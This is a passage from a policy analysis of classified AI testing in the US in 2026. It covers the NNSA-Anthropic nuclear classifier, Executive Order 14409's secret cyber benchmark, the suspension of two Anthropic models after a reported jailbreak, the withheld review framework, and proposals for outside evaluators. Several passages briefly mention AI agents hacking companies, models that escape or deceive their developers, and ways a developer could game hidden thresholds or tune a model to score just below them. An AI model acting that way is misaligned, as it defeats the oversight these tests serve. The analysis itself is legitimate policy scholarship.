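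The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups.

The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified information, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its customers' private conversations. To test the classifier, Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed which prompts the classifier should flag.

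The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. For all three figures to hold, about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the concerning ones. Eighty harmless prompts is a small sample for measuring false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flags as many as 4% of harmless conversations could still flag none of the 80.

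False alarms matter because real attempts to get help with a bomb are presumably very rare. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every real attempt. Anthropic got false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its live traffic, for example from people discussing news from the Middle East. It identified these with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending suspicious prompts without knowing it was running.

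An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could count the classifier's false alarms without a clearance, because anyone can see that a conversation about the news is harmless. Finding out what the classifier misses is much harder, because Anthropic has not published the list and only a weapons expert could say whether a subtle question is dangerous.

The published figures also measure only Anthropic's filter, a classifier that would score the same even if Claude knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The public therefore has a rough idea of how well the filter works, but doesn't know how much help Claude would give without it.

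Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another company could copy the approach, but it would need the NNSA to cooperate.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The nuclear work was a partnership with one company. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up secret testing that could apply to every major developer. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text. It told several agencies to do two things within 60 days:

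1. Develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials.
2. Design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to others, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

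An earlier draft set the review at 90 days. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for AI models.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could coach someone through making a virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The classified chemical and biological tests that CAISI and the national laboratories have worked on are a separate effort, so the order does little about the questions that are hardest for outside evaluators.

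Officials are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which lets the officials choose who sees them. By its own terms, the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. It doesn't mention states as recipients, though it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A state agency could therefore use a covered model to protect its own network without learning how the model scored.

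Christopher Koopman, who leads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the scheme is less voluntary than it sounds, because the NSA can label a model even if its developer declines to take part (Breaking Defense, 2026). A contributor to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong forum discussion, pointed out that most employees of AI companies have no clearance either. The people who built a model might not be allowed to know why the NSA considered it dangerous.

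The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found practical gaps. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. The review could miss risks if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days were too short.

The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The White House announced it in July as GOLD EAGLE, with the Treasury in the lead. It will probably help infrastructure operators more directly than any other part of the order. But it depends on the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which could soon lapse. A senior official said that without the act the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

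### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit against the government, notes that this was the first time the bureau had used its export-control powers to control access to a model.

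The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic cut off everybody, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from American ones in 90 minutes. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law was a strained fit. Officials could in principle have put the models on the government's list of controlled items, but the category for AI model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

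The government published no test score, threshold or description of the danger. The benchmark was not due until August, so the decision is very unlikely to have been based on a finished version. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision.

If that is right, the strongest action the federal government took against an AI model in 2026 began with evidence from a private company. Outsiders can also check a jailbreak, because anyone with the method and access to the model can try it. Officials may also have had classified reasons, such as intelligence that a foreign government was about to use the models, which would help explain the 90-minute deadline. But they have not said so, even in general terms.

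The government soon let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Becker, 2026) put the group at about 100 organisations, which officials named in an unpublished annex. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had first worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. Outsiders don't know what weakness Anthropic fixed, so they can't judge whether the fix was good enough or whether other companies' models had the same problem.

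In late June, OpenAI limited its new models to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request and without any public order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. The text of the order is consistent with that conclusion, because its ban on mandatory licences applies only to what its own section authorises, and the June directive relied on a different law.

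### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. The White House went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on August 4, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

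Press reports that Protect Democracy collected give some idea of what the framework contains. It reportedly applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs every use. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

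The framework leaves out open models, which is a large gap because criminals often use them. The omission is partly understandable, since a voluntary American scheme can't bind a Chinese developer and nobody can recall an open model after its release. But an American company could submit an open model before release, which is the only time a review could make a difference.

A second gap is models that a company keeps to itself. The 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, so it has no start date if no release is planned. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development but doesn't have to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own testing. The NSA seems to want more access than the framework gives it. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy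 director hoped for access to every model but would not say which companies were taking part.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. On September 1 it sued four federal bodies to get an answer (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

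Josh Becker, a California state senator, supported the suit with a sworn declaration. California's legislature was then considering a bill, SB 813, to set up a commission and a system of independent organisations that would check AI models against safety standards. Some of those standards could overlap with the federal framework. Legislators had to decide whether to copy the federal rules, add to them or depart from them, but "no member of the Legislature is permitted to read the federal framework". Meanwhile, federal officials were arguing that federal law might override state AI laws.

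Becker's complaint complicates the claim that states lack the information to regulate AI. California was asking for a document that a White House official had called unclassified and that several AI companies, including some that state law regulates, had already seen.

The first records arrived in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the White House science office had released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out except the names of two officials involved. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework.

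On October 30 the government refused to release any of the main documents, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of 30 records:

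| Record | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

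The government cited the draft order as the record of its legal authority. The messages naming trusted partners began on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules for approving them.

The government now argues that releasing the withheld information could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The order classifies only the benchmark. Perhaps a few paragraphs of the framework are classified and the official was speaking loosely, or perhaps officials classified it later. The classification rules allow them to classify a document after somebody has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. But unless everyone at the August 4 meeting had a clearance, some of the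 framework must be suitable for people without one. No court appears to have ruled on whether the refusal was lawful.

### CAISI's public reports

In June, soon after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* also carried the story. That month, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote a letter about the reported halt. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI could not publish its assessments.

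Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and Khanna's letter cites it. Officials may have lifted the pause by then, or may have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model than those of an American one.

CAISI's reports have been useful to outsiders. Its work on Cybench, for example, showed that models can look up the answers, so a university could check for this in its own tests. CAISI also has agreements with several companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to test models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Outside researchers have few other ways to learn about tests on unreleased models. Under the order, the NSA makes the decision, and CAISI's parent body is only consulted on the benchmark. The NSA has published no scores.

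### One agency sets the test and marks it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The article also objects that there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can tell whether officials chose partners fairly.

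The order is a little ambiguous on the first point. The director decides on "the threshold", but developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a model meets it, so another agency could in theory make that second decision. The NSA helps to run the benchmark, though, so the criticism would still have force.

Even if the NSA makes no mistakes about hacking, its test can misclassify a model by chance. Suppose the benchmark had 50 tasks and the threshold were 30 correct answers, or 60%. A model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run would still reach the threshold more than a quarter of the time, and one that would solve 65% would miss it nearly one time in five. How much this matters depends on how many tasks there are and how often the NSA repeats them. The agency could publish both numbers without revealing the tasks.

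DHS's faulty formula for chemical plants is a reason to worry, because the plants could not check their own tiers. Nuclear plant owners at least know what standard they have to meet under the design basis threat.

The NSA has advantages that no private evaluator can match. It employs people who break into well-defended networks for a living, and it can test models on flaws that the public doesn't know about. Its benchmark is therefore probably at least as good as the public ones at measuring hacking skill. Critics object that outsiders have to take this on trust.

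### What secrecy protects

Two arguments support keeping the tests secret. The first is that a published test soon stops measuring anything, because new models may have learned the answers in training. The second is that a published framework would help the country's enemies. The Next Web, though it criticises the secrecy, argues that a sophisticated adversary could read what the government checks and look for help with whatever it doesn't. If the test includes undisclosed software flaws, publishing it would also reveal them to hackers.

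Both arguments are good ones for hiding the tasks. They are weaker for the other things the government has kept to itself:

| What is secret | What publishing it would risk | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Companies could train on them, and hackers could learn of hidden flaws | Check whether the tasks are realistic |
| The threshold | A company could tune its model to score just below it | Predict or contest a decision |
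| Each model's score | Criminals could learn which model to use | Compare the NSA's results with public tests |
| The trusted partners' names | Hackers could learn who has the most powerful models | Spot favouritism |
| The criteria for choosing partners, and the review procedure | Very little | Check that officials follow their own rules |

Keeping the threshold from the public may not stop companies from gaming it. A developer that submits several models and learns whether each is covered can work out roughly what the threshold is. Whether to keep the scores secret is harder to decide, but public tests already give criminals a fair idea of which models are best at hacking.

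An evaluator can be close to the intelligence services and still publish. AISI consulted Britain's NCSC on Zero Energy and withheld the details of the network, but it published the results along with the test's limits and its own setup error, so outsiders could account for them. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, the first outside government to suspect it would probably be a developer whose model had received an unexpected label.

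## What arrangements would let outside evaluators do the job?

An outside evaluator needs information from both federal agencies and AI companies. The agencies have the classified scores, the answer keys and the intelligence about attackers. The companies have the unreleased models, the details of their safeguards and the records of what customers ask for. States have started to make the companies hand over some of what they have. Most plans for sharing the agencies' information have some precedent in the protection of power plants, elections and computer networks.

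### What state laws already collect

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. CSIS compared their main terms:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Enacted, but not yet in force in July 2026 |
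| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Time allowed if someone may die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Mandatory |

Legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory outside evaluation into their bills, then removed it before the final versions after industry objected.

In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the reporting portal, which the office's cybersecurity unit runs. Large developers also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

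These summaries cover models that a company keeps to itself, which the federal government's voluntary review may never reach.

California has its own secrecy rules, though. The law limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know" (text on Counsel Stack, a legal database). According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the public will get anonymised totals of incidents once a year from 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements.

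Cal OES probably does not have enough people who can judge what it receives. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) put the office's proposed budget at $3 billion and 1,914 positions, but $2.4 billion of that is for grants and disaster funding. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) listed ten gaps in the cybersecurity unit's work, including its capacity to respond to incidents. The office has since hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the fullest study of the law.

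*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators write stricter rules. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own precautions, and officials then check what they disclose. The study concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

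New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules under the state's law, mainly supervises banks and insurers. Detailed rules would help, because a company can satisfy California's law with very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework with a cursory description of its precautions. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define it.

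### What the companies keep

State reports probably miss much of what companies know about attempted misuse. Under SB 53, incidents are mainly stolen models, serious harm, and models that escape or deceive their developers. A conversation in which a customer asks for help with a weapon and is refused probably doesn't count, though such conversations are some of the best evidence anyone has about *N*, the number of groups with intent.

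California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) cites several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. Newsom asked for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the reporting rules, but did not ask about customers' failed attempts at misuse.

Outside evaluators also usually get only "black-box" access, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't look inside it, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They often have days rather than weeks to test models. AISI and Apollo Research, a private safety lab, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

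Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers only, with minimal information about the model | A minor update |
| 2 | Some internal data, with substantial information | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A release decision that depends on the result |

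The level of access can change an evaluator's conclusion. Suppose a model gives a dangerous correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times will miss it about 90% of the time, while an attacker who asks thousands of times will probably find it. At the second level, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and could use these to calculate the one-in-1,000 chance directly if the answer is short.

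An outside evaluator could leak a company's trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

Companies currently decide how much access to give evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators get non-public information through private contracts, and that developers can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An auditor with a security clearance would face the same limits, because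 they don't come from federal secrecy.

### Clearances for a few state officials and auditors

Existing rules already allow a federal agency to sponsor state AI officials for clearances. DHS set a goal of clearing three election officials per state. At that rate, the three states with frontier AI laws would need nine clearances, which would add very little to the requests CISA already expects from the private sector.

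Khan thinks policymakers will have to solve the clearance problem. OpenAI and Lehane stress that states lack access to classified intelligence, but they treat this as a reason to move the work to Washington and do not propose giving state officials clearances.

Clearances would help an official set priorities. Suppose a cleared manager at Cal OES learns that a foreign group is trying to use a particular company's model. The manager could have uncleared staff read that company's reports first, without telling them why. But the manager could not cite the intelligence in public or in a lawsuit, and would still need to understand AI tests to use it well.

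Security clearances would help auditors less, because auditors usually have to publish. An audit firm could have one or two people cleared to check its conclusions against classified results, while the rest of the team worked from open evidence.

### Federal research centers as assessors

Federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit laboratories that do long-term work for the government. In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department choose some of these centers as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision on each model.

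The centers have secure buildings, technical staff and existing contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. According to the proposal itself, another assessor would add time and expense. Time may be the bigger problem. If an assessor took 10 days of a 30-day review, the agencies would have only 20 left.

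Carnegie Mellon's study of the Pentagon's 2011 cyber pilot is the closest precedent. The researchers reported frankly that the NSA's secrets had added little, but the Pentagon did not publish their report. A research center can therefore be candid with the agency that funds it and still leave the states uninformed. Requiring an unclassified summary with every assessment would reduce that problem.

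### When the agency being checked controls the clearance

Research centers would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department. The department funds several of them, and it includes the NSA, whose benchmark they would be checking.

Clearances add to this dependence. An assessor keeps its access only while an agency agrees that it needs the information, and the agency can withdraw that agreement without accusing anyone of misconduct. If half of an assessor's staff work on classified contracts, losing access could cost it half its income, so it has a reason to soften its criticism of the agency even if nobody threatens it.

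The government has also taken clearances away for political reasons. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The same memorandum suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An AI evaluator would have to consider that example before publicly disputing the NSA's verdict on a model.

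Having a different agency sponsor clearances would help a little. The Energy Department could sponsor clearances for people who review the NSA's benchmark, and other agencies would generally have to accept those clearances. But the NSA could still argue that the reviewers had no need to see its tasks.

GAO is a better candidate because it answers to Congress and has criticised secret work in public before, as in its 2006 review of the NRC's threat standard. It would need AI specialists, perhaps from one of the research centers. Intelligence agencies have also often resisted its audits.

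It is also hard to keep evaluators independent of the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it and made an early version of the secrecy argument in 2024, now works at OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected the study, but few people know the subject well, and they move between the companies and the bodies that judge them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction.

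### Verification organisations that CAISI would license

The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have private "independent verification organisations" regularly check whether AI companies' precautions are adequate. CAISI would license these organisations, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of any that broke the rules. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, to cover both this and its other work.

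Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft. Bullock thinks its audit system could work much better than Illinois's because CAISI could set minimum standards. But the draft is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. A company might comply just by hiring an auditor and opening its records, even if it then ignored the auditor's advice.

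What auditors check matters as much as who licenses them. Khan points out that auditing whether a company follows its own framework does not test whether the framework is any good. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* compares such an audit to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is consistent, and argues that auditors should also repeat the company's capability tests and attack its safeguards.

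Mock attacks on nuclear plants led to improvements because the NRC could act on the results, so a licensed auditor would also need a regulator that could act on its findings. To keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to supervise them, as one does for accountants in the United States. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm.

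Khan questions whether private auditors are the right choice. With only about five leading developers to assess, government evaluators might be faster and more independent. This argument would be weaker if the government did not want to find risks.

A CAISI licence could also help organisations get security clearances, because CAISI could sponsor those it licensed, which have no obvious federal sponsor now. But assessors would then depend on the agency again, which would be a problem if they ever had to criticise CAISI's own tests.

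California has started its own version. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates a voluntary class of approved verification organisations (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. State officials must publish their criteria for approving organisations by May 1, 2027. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

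Many evaluators want clearer rules. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

On November 18 Newsom's administration went much further, recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the proposal, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. California's 2024 bill had required developers to be able to shut their models down, and CSIS wrote as recently as this summer that the idea had lost support.

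Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for urgency, so an ordinary bill might not apply until 2028.

Because California can license auditors but can't give them security clearances, its verification organisations could check almost everything about a model except the answers that only cleared scientists can grade.

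### A public version of the secret threshold

The NSA could describe what a covered model can do without releasing the tasks it uses to find out. A hypothetical specification might read: "In at least 3 of 10 attempts, each costing under $1,000, the model takes over a company network of 100 machines with current updates and a human security team on duty." Any well-equipped evaluator could then build such a network and run the test.

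The design basis threat for nuclear plants uses this method. Plants receive the details as protected information, and AI evaluators would need either the same arrangement or a public text. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a narrower step, that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The administration has so far done the opposite, withholding even the framework that describes its review.

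The main drawback would be the time required of NSA experts, who would have to revise the specification far more often than the NRC revises its design basis threat.

Companies would probably lobby over the wording of the specification, as the nuclear industry did over the size of a truck bomb. Some might train a model to fall just short of it. Evaluators could make that harder by building their own networks from the specification, as NRC inspectors write new scenarios for each plant. Precise wording would also matter, because AISI and Irregular have already used "hardened" in different ways.

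If the specification were public, California could adopt it as one of its baseline standards. State auditors and the NSA would then test for the same thing, and if their results disagreed, that would suggest one of the tests was wrong.

### Sealed tests that return only a score

In a sealed test, a cleared laboratory would put its secret questions to a model and tell the outside evaluator only how well the model did. CRISP already handles electricity companies' network data in a similar way.

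The laboratory needs to keep its questions secret, and the company needs to protect its model. If the laboratory sends its questions through the company's normal service, the company's computers will record them. If the company sends a copy of the model to the laboratory, someone there might steal it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses tools that could protect companies' models during outside tests. One is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company could load its model into the enclave and the laboratory could load its questions, and only the score would come out. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools are still slow for large computations and awkward to operate.

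A company could also work out the answers from its scores. Suppose a test has 50 true-or-false questions and the laboratory reports the exact number correct. The company could change one answer and resubmit, and the score would rise if the new answer was right and fall if it was wrong. After about 50 submissions, the company would know the whole answer key. The laboratory could prevent this by limiting how often anyone may submit and by reporting only a broad band, such as "below expert level".

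If the laboratory gives only a band, though, outsiders can't catch its mistakes. DHS's formula for chemical plants had the same problem. The laboratory should therefore let an independent cleared reviewer see the questions and the marking.

Sealed tests would be easiest for open-weight models, because the laboratory could download the model and test it on its own secure computers without asking the company for anything. The results would also cover models that the federal framework leaves out.

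### A duty to warn the states

Under the remaining arrangement, federal law would require an agency to warn the state when a classified test contradicts a developer's published assessment, for example by finding that a model gives serious help with biological weapons when the developer said it did not. The agency would have a fixed number of days to tell the state not to rely on the assessment. The warning would need to name only the model, the document and the broad subject.

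Intelligence agencies already have a similar duty in another setting. A 2015 directive requires them to warn people when they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, with exceptions when a warning would endanger sources or methods. Nobody appears to have proposed such a duty for AI assessments.

This arrangement would cost little, but the history of federal warnings to election officials suggests it would fail if the law were loosely worded. The law would have to set a deadline and name the recipient, which in California could be Cal OES. Defining "contradict" would be difficult. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

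A warning could also be wrong, so the agency would need to state its confidence and let the developer request a new test.

Without new powers, California could do little beyond asking the company for an explanation. Its attorney general can sue over misleading statements, but could not present a classified result in open court. If legislators adopt the November recommendations, the state could order an independent retest and, in an emergency, a shutdown. Federal officials would have more reason to warn a state that can act, though some might hesitate for fear that it would overreact.

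### Would the federal bills leave the states a role?

The June House draft would have taken much of this work away from the states for three years. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and it defined development to include a company's decision, before release, on whether a model meets safety thresholds. Newsom's proposed testing during training would probably fall within that definition. The draft exempts "post-deployment activities", so some rules on what happens after release might survive, but Bullock calls the exemption opaque and expects courts to struggle with its wording.

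Khan objects that if Congress cancels state laws before CAISI has written its standards and evaluators have learned to apply them, nothing will be in place to replace those laws. California already collects reports under SB 53, so the country would lose a working, though thinly staffed, system.

The proposals before Congress in December 2026 would leave states much more authority than earlier ones. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. The three are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan had accepted broad preemption of state laws only six months earlier.

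Most parts of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and state laws would provide much of the oversight until then. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them, perhaps with different terms. Keeping the state laws would let California continue to get information from companies. But unless Congress also required federal agencies to share their findings, a state would still depend on those agencies' goodwill for any classified result.
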